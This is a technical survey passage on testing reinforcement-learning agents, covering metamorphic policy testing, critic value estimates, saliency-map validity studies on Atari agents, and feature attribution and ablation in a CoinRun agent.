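A low value can also mean that no policy could avoid failure from that state. For instance, if the ramp is blocked, no change to the robot's policy can prevent its falls from the ledge. A tester who searches for the lowest values will tend to collect states like this, where any mistake the agent made came earlier.

Work on action-policy testing, which applies ideas from software testing to agents that act in sequences, tries to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, say that a policy π has a bug in state s if

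P(π,s) > P\*(s)

where P(π,s) is the probability that π fails from s, and P\*(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve there. The distinction matters in practice. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they used search to examine the test states from which their agent failed, and at least 50% of the failures were unavoidable.

Since the best possible policy is usually unknown, P\*(s) is too. Eniser and colleagues get around this by comparing related states. Suppose an agent is driving on a busy highway in state s, and a tester removes one of the cars ahead to get state t. This cannot make the task harder, because any policy that avoids a crash in s could do exactly the same in t. They call t a relaxation of s. If the agent nevertheless crashes more often in t than in s, then

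P(π,t) > P(π,s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t)

The tester observed the first inequality. The second holds because no policy beats the best one, and the third because t is at least as easy as s. Therefore P(π,t) > P\*(t), so the crashes in t are partly the agent's fault. The tester has shown this without knowing the best policy.

The technique is a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester who doesn't know a program's correct output checks whether its outputs for related inputs compare as they should. Eniser and colleagues collected varied states by random walks through the game. For each state, they generated up to 500 harder versions, by adding a car on the highway or raising the ground under the spacecraft, and looked for one that the agent handled better. They estimated each failure probability from 50 runs, so one state could take about 25,000 extra episodes. With so many noisy comparisons,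 a harder version could look safer by chance. Their highway game was small enough for an exact calculation, which found an average of 588.7 states with bugs, while the comparison method identified 553.2.

A cheaper variant fixes the random seed, so that the traffic behaves the same way every time and each state needs only one run. It found only 71.2 bugs on the highway, out of 79.8 that an exact method found under the same restriction. (A bug under one fixed seed is not always a bug by the definition above, because the fatal decision might have been a good bet in other traffic. In LunarLander, however, 98% of them were.)

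They also tried using the policy's outputs to generate test states. In LunarLander, random actions quickly led to hopeless states. Drawing some actions from the policy's probabilities instead raised the number of bugs found from 22.5 to 59.1. This made little difference on the highway and in a walking game.

This check can show that a failure was avoidable but not that it was unavoidable, because the agent may do badly in all the harder versions too. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, likewise treats metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Eniser and colleagues had to design the relaxations by hand for each game. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues showed how to derive such comparisons automatically for classical planning problems. Their method found bugs much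 faster than existing checks based on search. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) extended policy testing to safety problems where the starting state and the effects of actions are uncertain.

None of this requires a critic, but a critic could greatly reduce the computation needed for the first pass. Suppose an agent's only reward is an undiscounted penalty for failing. If its critic assigns a lower value to a highway when one car is removed, either one of the two estimates is wrong or the policy has a bug on the emptier highway. Checking for such a contradiction takes two queries and no episodes, so the tester can run episodes only from states where one turns up.

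### How accurate critics are

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that learned value estimators fail to fit the true value function. According to the summary of their results in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), the value estimates reduced the noise in training only marginally compared with using no baseline.

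It may seem strange that an agent can learn well from a bad critic. The reason is that the critic supplies only a baseline. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update for each action is proportional to the return minus a baseline b(s). The baseline's average contribution is

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. A bad baseline makes the updates noisier but leaves their average unchanged. Methods such as PPO normally use the critic in other ways too, so its errors can introduce some bias. But a high-scoring agent is still weak evidence of an accurate critic.

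Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, report that value networks still get stuck in local optima and fit the actual return poorly. They make slightly altered copies of the critic and search among them for one that fits better, without running any extra episodes. This improved the value predictions, and the agents achieved higher returns in standard robot-control tasks. A tester might be able to use the same method to improve a critic before relying on it.

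A critic's overall accuracy is only indirect evidence of how useful it is for testing. An inaccurate critic can still be useful if it ranks states correctly. For example, adding 20 to every estimate would make the critic inaccurate but would not change which states a tester tries first. A critic could also be accurate on average but wrong about the few states in which the agent fails, because those states contribute little to the average.

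### What the actor and critic each represent

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what changes when the actor and critic no longer share a network body. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, between each network's internal features and various facts about the game. For PPO agents in Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the changes relative to a shared network were:

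| What the features carry information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

They explain the split with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It earns more reward for accepting a good part or rejecting a defective one than for making a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor only has to distinguish good parts from defective ones. The critic needs the number of parts left, because this determines the remaining reward. If the agent always decides correctly, it earns the same reward for a good part as for a defective one, so the critic can predict the value perfectly without distinguishing between them.

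Suppose the actor has a rare flaw and accepts one unusual kind of defective part. A critic that can't distinguish good parts from bad ones won't assign a lower value when that part appears. But it will assign low values near the end of every shift, when few parts are left and nothing is wrong. A tester who picked the states with the lowest values would mostly test the last part on the line. In tasks like this, it makes more sense to compare states from the same stage of an episode.

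The extra information about training levels may also let a critic partly recognise a level and recall how well the agent usually does there. That would not help in new levels, which are often the ones testers care about most. Garcin and colleagues treat this kind of information as a sign of overfitting.

The separation is not complete, though. The actor's features carried 37% more information about value than those of a shared network, even though training did not directly reward the actor for predicting value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data. The critic's estimates affect which actions training reinforces, and therefore which situations the agent later encounters.

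### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment is a direct comparison of methods for choosing test states, run on undisturbed agents. Kos and Song came close when they kept the number of alterations nearly equal, but they measured the damage from errors they had forced. An experimenter could take several trained agents and their critics, some with shared networks and some with separate ones, and draw a large pool of starting states for each agent. The experimenter would then choose states at random, by the lowest value, by the largest action gap and by a failure predictor of the kind that Uesato and colleagues trained, running the same number of episodes for each method. The comparison should also include a simple hand-written measure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, because it takes almost no effort or computation.

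Each method should be scored by the number of distinct avoidable failures it finds. Otherwise, a method could score well by choosing states from which failure is unavoidable. If the agent fails from 1% of the randomly chosen states and 3% of the low-value ones, about 770 episodes per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent fails as rarely as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, random choice would find almost no failures, so the failure predictor would have to be the baseline instead.

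The experimenter should also look up the critic's estimate at the start of every failure that the other methods found. The proportion with high estimates is the share of these failures that a search for low values would miss. If most had low estimates, testers would have good reason to ask for the critic along with the agent. They would have little reason to ask for it if choosing low-value states worked better than choosing at random but no better than choosing states by their distance to the nearest obstacle.

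## Do saliency maps show what an agent acts on?

A value estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show which parts of the screen produced it. Researchers use saliency maps to identify those parts. If a map shows that an agent reacts strongly to something irrelevant, or barely reacts to something dangerous, a tester knows what to try changing in the next test. This only works if the map is accurate, which is less certain than the pictures suggest.

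### How the maps are made

A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, takes the least computation. For each pixel xᵢ, the tester calculates ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which an output f changes with that pixel's brightness. With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives the rate for every pixel. Researchers can also divide an output among features inside the network, as those studying CoinRun did. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret. Changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to make it look unlike a real one, so a map may show sensitivity to specks that the game would never display.

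They blur a small patch of the frame instead and measure how much the agent's output changes. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. If the ball in Pong is at that point, the blur makes its position less certain without adding the sharp edges that a grey square would. The saliency of the point for the policy is

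S_π = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here π_u stands for the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into action probabilities. The formula squares the change in each action's score and adds up the squares. The saliency for the value estimate is S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Greydanus and colleagues calculated it for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered copies of an 80 × 80 frame. Grey-box access is enough if the network returns its logits.

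Object masking, a method of Iyer and colleagues, gives one score per object. A program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures of them, and paints over one object at a time. The saliency of an object is

S = Q(s,â) − Q(s′,â)

where â is the action the agent chose, s is the original screen and s′ is the screen without the object.

Attention maps are available only for agents with an attention mechanism, a part of the network that gives each piece of information a weight and passes on the weighted sum. A common formula for the weights is

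wᵢ = e^(h·kᵢ) / Σ e^(h·kⱼ)

where h is the network's summary of the current screen and each k is a vector that stands for one piece of information. If the pieces are regions of the screen, the weights form a map. In the agent that Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built, each k is instead a learned pattern linked to a particular action and a fixed return. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, point out that developers have to train such a mechanism together with the agent, so a tester can't add one to a finished agent.

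### Policy maps and value maps

A tester also has to decide which output to map, the policy (actor) or the value function (critic). Greydanus and colleagues mapped both for their A3C agents, and the maps often differed a lot, even though the actor and critic shared a network. In Breakout, the trained actor reacted to the ball and paddle, while the critic reacted to the corner where the agent was digging its tunnel. In Space Invaders, the actor reacted to an alien when the agent began to aim at it, and the critic reacted later, when the reward was close.

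An actor-critic agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so only the policy map is directly relevant to its behavior. For the driving agent that ran over pedestrians, a value map could still show whether they affected the critic's estimates at all.

Each Q-value in a DQN agent combines how good the state is with how good the action is, so it is easy to confuse what affects the agent's estimate of the state with what affects its choice of action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) therefore assessed maps separately on the Q-value and on the advantage in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. For example, the score displayed on the screen is a good indicator of the current state's value, and four of the five methods they compared regularly highlighted it. The method that best identified what affected the choice of action did not highlight the score in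 any map they looked at.

### The hint-pixel agents

The best evidence that a saliency map can expose a flaw comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues planted a flaw on purpose. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each Atari frame to encode the move to which a strong expert agent gave the highest probability, then trained agents to predict the expert's moves. These agents could do well by using only the hints. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels.

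After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the experimenters could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games they tried, the saliency maps clearly showed that the agents with real hints reacted to the hint pixels, while the control agents reacted to the game.

They also showed videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout to 31 students, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

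| | Can't tell | Agent using hints | Control agent (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video and saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also named the hint pixels as the main thing the flawed agent used. The maps helped, but about four in ten students still did not pick the right agent. Every student answered without the maps first, so some may have changed their answers because they were asked again.

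The flaw was also unusually easy for a map to expose, because the hint pixels had no other role in the game and any reaction to them was suspicious. If an agent uses a real object in the wrong way, for instance if it can aim at a tunnel only on the left of the screen, its map may look sensible. Scrambling the hints would have directly tested the agents' reliance on them, but Greydanus and colleagues report no such test.

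The experimenters also used maps to work out why some agents played badly. Several partly trained MsPacman agents reacted to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts. This led the experimenters to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. The designer had in effect forgotten the penalty, as in the ledge example. A tester who began by reading the reward function would have found this without a map.

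### What happened when experimenters changed the game

Greydanus and colleagues also drew untested conclusions from saliency maps. Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the agent reacted to little except its own paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited this particular opponent. A tester could check this by making the opponent move differently.

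This is one of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected from 11 of the 90 papers they looked at. In all 46, the researchers took the salient areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Three of the claims have further experimental support. One is Rupprecht and colleagues' finding about the submarine's oxygen, and the other two are from Annasamy and Sycara.

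To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues distinguish interventions by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player to a new position |

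In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that accidentally changes more than intended. Most saliency methods rely on distortions, but testing a claim about a concept such as "tunnel" requires a semantics-preserving change, which alters something else about the scene while the tunnel remains a tunnel.

They trained A2C agents on two games and made their changes in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets experimenters set any part of the game state. For each claim, they drew gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

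In the Breakout test described earlier, the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as on its being a tunnel. However, the researchers measured only saliency, not whether the agent still sent the ball towards the tunnel. Testers can still use the dependence on location as a hint, because an agent that has learned about tunnels in one place may play worse when they appear elsewhere.

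Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since the game is deterministic and the score shows how far the agent has got. They altered the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
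- They changed it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and reduced it at every step.

Over the first 1,000 steps, the reward differed from normal play under all four changes, typically because the agent died early. The paper says in particular that the agent's performance degraded under the two changes that made the score jump around. The saliency of the score, however, stayed close to what it was in normal play. In the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. (The paper's text says that all but one of these correlations are insignificant, but in its table all but one are significant. The significance tests may mean little anyway, because successive steps of a game are not independent.) So the map highlighted something that mattered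 to the agent, but its brightness did not indicate how much harm a change would do.

The remaining claim was that the Amidar agent recognises enemies close to it and so avoids them. It was based on close enemies seeming more salient. The experimenters recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They report no substantial correlation, which is too strong for the blur maps, where all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the experimenters changed the enemies' positions directly, these correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, and the other maps showed even less effect. Presumably something else that varies with distance in ordinary play, such as the part of the board, affects the saliency.

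None of this shows whether the agent can avoid a nearby enemy. To find out, a tester would have to put an enemy next to the player and let the agent keep playing. A tester who trusted the saliency map might not run this test.

### Maps drawn from random networks

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and redrew the map each time. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

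Plain gradient maps passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in an image without using a trained network. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image, or approximate this. Their values changed with random weights, but the object's outlines remained visible, so a person comparing the maps by eye could easily miss the difference. This effect was most prominent in images with an empty background, which many Atari screens have.

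A method that fails this check is useless to a tester because it would produce the same map for a safe agent and a dangerous one. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since maps can mislead even when the method is sensitive to the weights, as in the Breakout and Amidar results.

Huber and colleagues ran the check on DQN agents in four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. Most of the methods they tried passed, but the maps from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when they randomized the output layer. This layer turns the network's features into action values, so it has the greatest effect on the decision. The problem came from the method's formula, which adds up the changes for all actions. The blur wasn't the cause, since black circles gave much the same result. When Huber and colleagues measured the change for the chosen action only, the maps became far more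 dependent on the output layer. A bright patch in one of the original maps may therefore mean only that the agent registers something there, not that it influences the chosen action.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the check's result depends on the images used. In its tasks where each image had several objects but only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. It seems safest to run the check on the agent under test, in states with several objects on the screen, rather than rely on a list of approved methods.

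### More specific maps

One reply to the critics is that older maps answered too vague a question. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give a chess position in which removing the white queen makes every move worse. The older methods mark the queen as salient, although she plays no part in the move the agent chose. Their own method, SARFA, uses two quantities. Δp is the fall in the softmax probability of the chosen action when the tester removes or blurs something. D measures how much the probabilities of the other actions change relative to each other (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes). The saliency is

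S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1/(1 + D)

With the invented Q-values used earlier for a Pong ball about to arrive, the methods give quite different results. The agent chooses "up", and each row shows what might happen to the Q-values if the tester hid one thing on the screen:

| Hidden | Q(up), Q(stay), Q(down) | Sum over all actions | Chosen action only | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9, −0.3, −1.0 | | | |
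| Displayed score | 0.4, −0.8, −1.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ball | −0.3, −0.3, −1.0 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Opponent's paddle | 0.9, 0.9, −1.0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.36 |

The "sum" column applies Greydanus and colleagues' formula to the Q-values, and the next column uses Iyer and colleagues' formula. SARFA correctly assigns no saliency to the score, because hiding it lowers all the Q-values equally. It gives the opponent's paddle a lower saliency than the ball because hiding the paddle only raises another action's Q-value. The reduction is modest, since D is only about 0.11.

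Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people solve chess puzzles. Forty club-level players tried fifteen puzzles and solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA, 41% with the blur method's formula and 25% with object masking. They describe object masking as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. In a separate comparison, SARFA's maps best matched the pieces that three experts had marked as important.

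Both measures score a map higher when it matches what a good human player would look at. A tester is more interested in cases where the agent uses something a sensible person would ignore, like the hint pixels. A method that always highlighted the sensible pieces would score well in these studies but hide that kind of flaw.

Huber and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on human opinion. They started with a completely obscured screen and uncovered about 1.2% at a time, beginning with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the map is faithful to the agent, the agent's preference for its original action should recover quickly, so a larger area under the recovery curve is better. For the MsPacman agent's advantage, SARFA scored 1.70 with the screen obscured in black, compared with 0.06 for a random map. With random noise instead of black, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random map −0.22.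 Using noise to make the SARFA maps as well raised that score to 1.12, but these maps then did about as badly as random ones on the black screens. No method did well on every version of the test. The maps seem to show what the agent reacts to when the screen is obscured in one way, and it may react differently when the screen is obscured in another.

### Learning to draw the map

Zuo and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2025, train a second network, VisionMask, to draw maps for one particular agent. For each possible action it produces a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The agent then receives the masked image

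s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

in which the background r replaces whatever the mask hides. Training rewards the network if the mask for the chosen action makes the agent choose that action again and the masks for other actions do not. The pixels left out should give the agent no reason to prefer any action, and the mask should cover only a small part of the screen. Training needs gradients through the agent. Afterwards, VisionMask draws a map from the screen alone.

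Their main measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the agent chooses the same action from the masked image as from the original:

| Game | Blur method | SARFA | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 16.9% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | 27.4% | 27.9% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% |
| MsPacman | 46.1% | 42.4% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 76.1% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving | 92.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |

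The comparison favours VisionMask because it was trained to do almost exactly what the table measures. High agreement doesn't prove that the mask shows what the agent acts on. VisionMask takes the whole screen as input, so it could learn to predict the agent's action and then uncover any patch that happens to trigger that action. It also did best on the insertion test in all six games, but its lead was small in two of them. On highway driving, it scored 25.8 and SARFA scored 25.6.

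The most useful evidence for a tester comes from three examples in which Zuo and colleagues removed something VisionMask had highlighted. Without the piranha plant, the Mario agent jumped right instead of moving left. Without the car in front, the Enduro agent accelerated, and without the shark, the Seaquest agent stopped firing. These changes in behavior support the maps, at least in these examples, but each reaction was sensible, so the removals exposed no flaw in the agents. In a survey of 63 people, over 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. Unlike the students who saw the hint-pixel agents, they were not asked a question with a right answer.

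### From a picture to a failed test

Annasamy and Sycara turned pictures of an agent's internals into tests that the agent failed, a year before Atrey and colleagues published their criticism. Their agent compares the screen with the stored patterns described earlier, and instead of using ordinary saliency maps, they trained a decoder to turn a pattern back into an image. The MsPacman images for a high return showed yellow blobs in many places, and they suspected that the agent had memorised positions of the player and the moves that went with them.

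If the agent had memorised its routes, it should ignore anything new beside a familiar one. When an extra pellet was placed next to a path from training, the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, the aliens' triangular formation was turned upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear the aliens. These are real failures to adapt, but they are only a couple of examples. The decoded images were also a rough guide, since the actions they suggested in MsPacman matched the agent's own at most 31% of the time. A tester who already suspected memorisation could have tried the same changes without any images.

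The Amidar experiment can serve as a model for going from an ordinary saliency map to a test:

1. Draw the map for the policy, and check that it changes when the network's weights are random. In Amidar, the displayed score is salient.
2. Write down a claim in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend: {score} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {to use the score as a guide to the board}, resulting in {following similar paths in each game}.
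3. Change the score in the game's state and let the game redraw the screen. Leave the player, the enemies and the paths as they were.
4. Predict the behaviour before running the agent. If the claim is right, the agent should leave its usual paths and earn less. If the score affects only the critic, the agent should play as before.
5. Run the agent many times with and without the change. The actual result was a change in reward, typically because of early deaths.

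The result shows that the score affects what the agent does, but not that the agent uses it as a guide, since unfamiliar digits might disturb the network either way. If the agent had memorised a move for each score, a fixed score should also have severely hurt its play, yet Atrey and colleagues single out the jumping scores. A sharper test would show the agent the score it normally has a little later in the game. If the agent uses the score to track its place in the game, it should then make the moves that belong to the later position.

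It is also unclear how much this failure matters in practice, because a real game never resets the score at random. A more realistic test would start the agent from the same position with different scores it could have reached by then. If the agent still dies early, the tester has found a failure that could happen in ordinary play.

### A trial against cheaper guesses

The successes so far are a few cases that the experimenters chose themselves. A test in which a program chooses what to change could measure how much the maps help find failures. In each of many game states, the program would move or alter the most salient object, a random object, or the object nearest to the player, by a similar amount each time, and then let the agent play on. If the agent fails in 10% of runs after a random change and in 20% after a change to a salient object, about 200 runs per method would give an 80%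 chance of detecting the difference. Only avoidable failures should count.

People may get more out of a saliency map than a program does, so the maps should also be tried with human testers. All testers would get the same videos and the same number of hours. Some would see the agent's real saliency maps, and others would see maps from a network with random weights, without knowing which they had. Each tester would propose changes to the game and predict what the agent would do. If both groups predicted equally well, the real maps would have done no more than prompt testers to look closely at the screen. If the real maps led to more correct predictions and exposed more of the agent's failures, and also did better than changing whatever was nearest to the player, they would be worth the tester's time.

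## What the features inside a CoinRun agent revealed about its failures

A saliency map marks parts of the screen, but a person still has to work out which object affected the agent's output. In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton tried to identify the objects by looking inside the network of an agent trained on CoinRun. They searched for features that respond to particular things in the game and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate. A year later, other researchers showed that agents trained on CoinRun had a serious flaw. We can compare the two studies to check whether the inspection revealed any sign of that flaw.

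### The game and the agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun as a simpler relative of platform games like Sonic. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to collect a single coin at the far right. The level ends if the player hits an enemy, a buzzsaw or another obstacle, or after 1,000 steps. The coin gives the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so experimenters can create as many new levels as they need.

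Hilton's team trained an agent with PPO for about two billion steps. The agent received one 64 × 64 image at a time and had no memory, so the game drew two small squares in the corner of each image to show how fast the agent was moving. The policy and value function shared every layer of the network except the last, which had nine outputs for the actions and one for the value.

Because the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is in effect the probability of reaching it, multiplied by 0.999 for each step needed to get there. If the agent is certain to reach a coin 51 steps away, the correct value is 95%. A value of 95% can therefore reflect distance, danger or both.

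### Finding the features

The team divided the value estimate among the activations of the third of five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. This layer has 32 channels. If A computes the layer's activations from the observation x, and F turns the activations into the value estimate, then V(x) = F(A(x)).

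A simple attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F at that point. This goes wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose the value estimate falls by 0.1 as a buzzsaw channel's activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays the same however strong the activation gets. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the simple method gives the buzzsaw no share of the estimate. The team used integrated gradients instead, which average the gradient over the whole way up from zero:

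attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

In the example, this attributes the full −0.1 to the buzzsaw. The attributions sum to exactly V(x) − F(0), the difference between the estimate and what the network would output if the layer's activations were all zero. In practice, the team approximated the integral with ten values of α.

This still leaves 32 grids of numbers for every image. To reduce them, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table M as the product of two smaller ones, M ≈ WH, with no negative entries. Each row of M represented one position in one image, and each column represented one channel. H describes a few groups of channels, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. Because attributions can be negative, the team put the positive and negative parts into separate rows. Most groups consisted largely of a single channel.

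People then named the groups by looking at the image patches that activated them most. One responded to coins, one to buzzsaws, one to enemies moving left, and one to anything moving right, including the agent itself. The attributions mostly had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but a buzzsaw sometimes raised the value estimate at one position and lowered it at the next.

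The team's best guess was that the signs become arbitrary when objects always appear together. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the end of the level should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate on every level where the coin and wall appear together.

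### Failures and false alarms

The agent failed about 1 level in 200. (A later count of 10,000 levels found 73 failures, which is closer to 1 in 140.) At that rate, simply running the agent on several hundred levels will usually produce a few failures, so the team did not need the features to find any. They used them to explain three failures that they had picked by hand:

- While the agent was in mid-air, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view. The agent moved too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for it to change course.
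- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy.
- The platform on which the agent was about to land dropped below the edge of the screen, and the agent did not move far enough to the right to reach it.

In the first and third cases, an agent with a memory could have accounted for the object it no longer saw. Chance often contributed too, because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. A tester could check these explanations by, for example, running the same jump many times with the enemy in front of the buzzsaw and many times with the enemy elsewhere. The team reports no such test, so the explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

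The team filtered the agent's steps by generalized advantage estimation (λ = 0.95) to look for mistakes that had not led to a failure. An unusually high or low advantage estimate means that something unexpected happened or the value estimate was wrong. They found two cases, which they called hallucinations, where a feature detected an object that wasn't there. In one, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In the other, the value estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for one step because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background.

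The filter can give such mistakes a misleading sign. When the estimate returns from 85% to 94%, the temporal-difference error is 0.999 × 0.94 − 0.85 = +0.089, so the false buzzsaw makes an ordinary action look unusually successful. An actual death from a state valued at 95% gives an error of −0.95. A tester who looks only at the most negative errors will therefore see mostly deaths and may miss false alarms altogether.

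Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did, so the filter found errors in the critic but no new failure as defined here. The errors do suggest where to look for one, because the features are in layers that the actor shares with the critic. A background that triggered the buzzsaw feature for longer might make the agent jump at the wrong moment. A tester could search the generated levels for such backgrounds, or build some.

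### Removing a feature from the weights

To check that the features did what their names suggested, the team edited the network's weights. If the vector v describes how a feature combines the channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The team built P into the weights of the next layer, which then no longer received the feature. Since most features were close to a single channel, this was much like disconnecting that channel. If the buzzsaw feature really is how the agent detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them more often but still avoid everything else.

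They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused each failure:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving-enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

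Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common without increasing other kinds of death. This is much stronger evidence of what the feature does than a convincing picture of it. Removing the feature for enemies moving left also increased deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

The last row shows that the edit only partly removed the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. An agent that could not detect them at all should fail about as often as the original agent does when they are invisible. The edit produced only 39% of the increase in failures caused by making buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50%, but further repetitions damaged the agent's other abilities. The team concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

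The 39% doesn't directly measure how much of the detection the team had found, because a buzzsaw is on the screen for many steps and the agent may need to detect it only once to avoid it. If the edited agent still detected a buzzsaw on one step in ten, independently each time, it would have a 65% chance of detecting it at least once in ten steps. The feature could therefore account for most of the detection at any one step, even though removing it causes far fewer deaths than making the buzzsaws invisible. A tester can't conclude that the agent will hit a buzzsaw just because the buzzsaw feature is inactive.

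In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They looked at the activations and identified 11 of the 128 channels in one layer that tracked the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze, the most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Editing the channels could also steer the agent towards a chosen square, but moving the cheese there worked better, so they concluded that they had not found everything the network uses to seek cheese.

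### Readable features need varied levels

Hilton's team found readable features only in agents trained on many different levels. An agent trained on a fixed set of 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly during each episode, as if it had memorised the number of steps left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features for the aspects of its task that vary enough during training, and not for the others. This fits the CoinRun results, since the game varies the arrangement of objects and the readable features detected objects.

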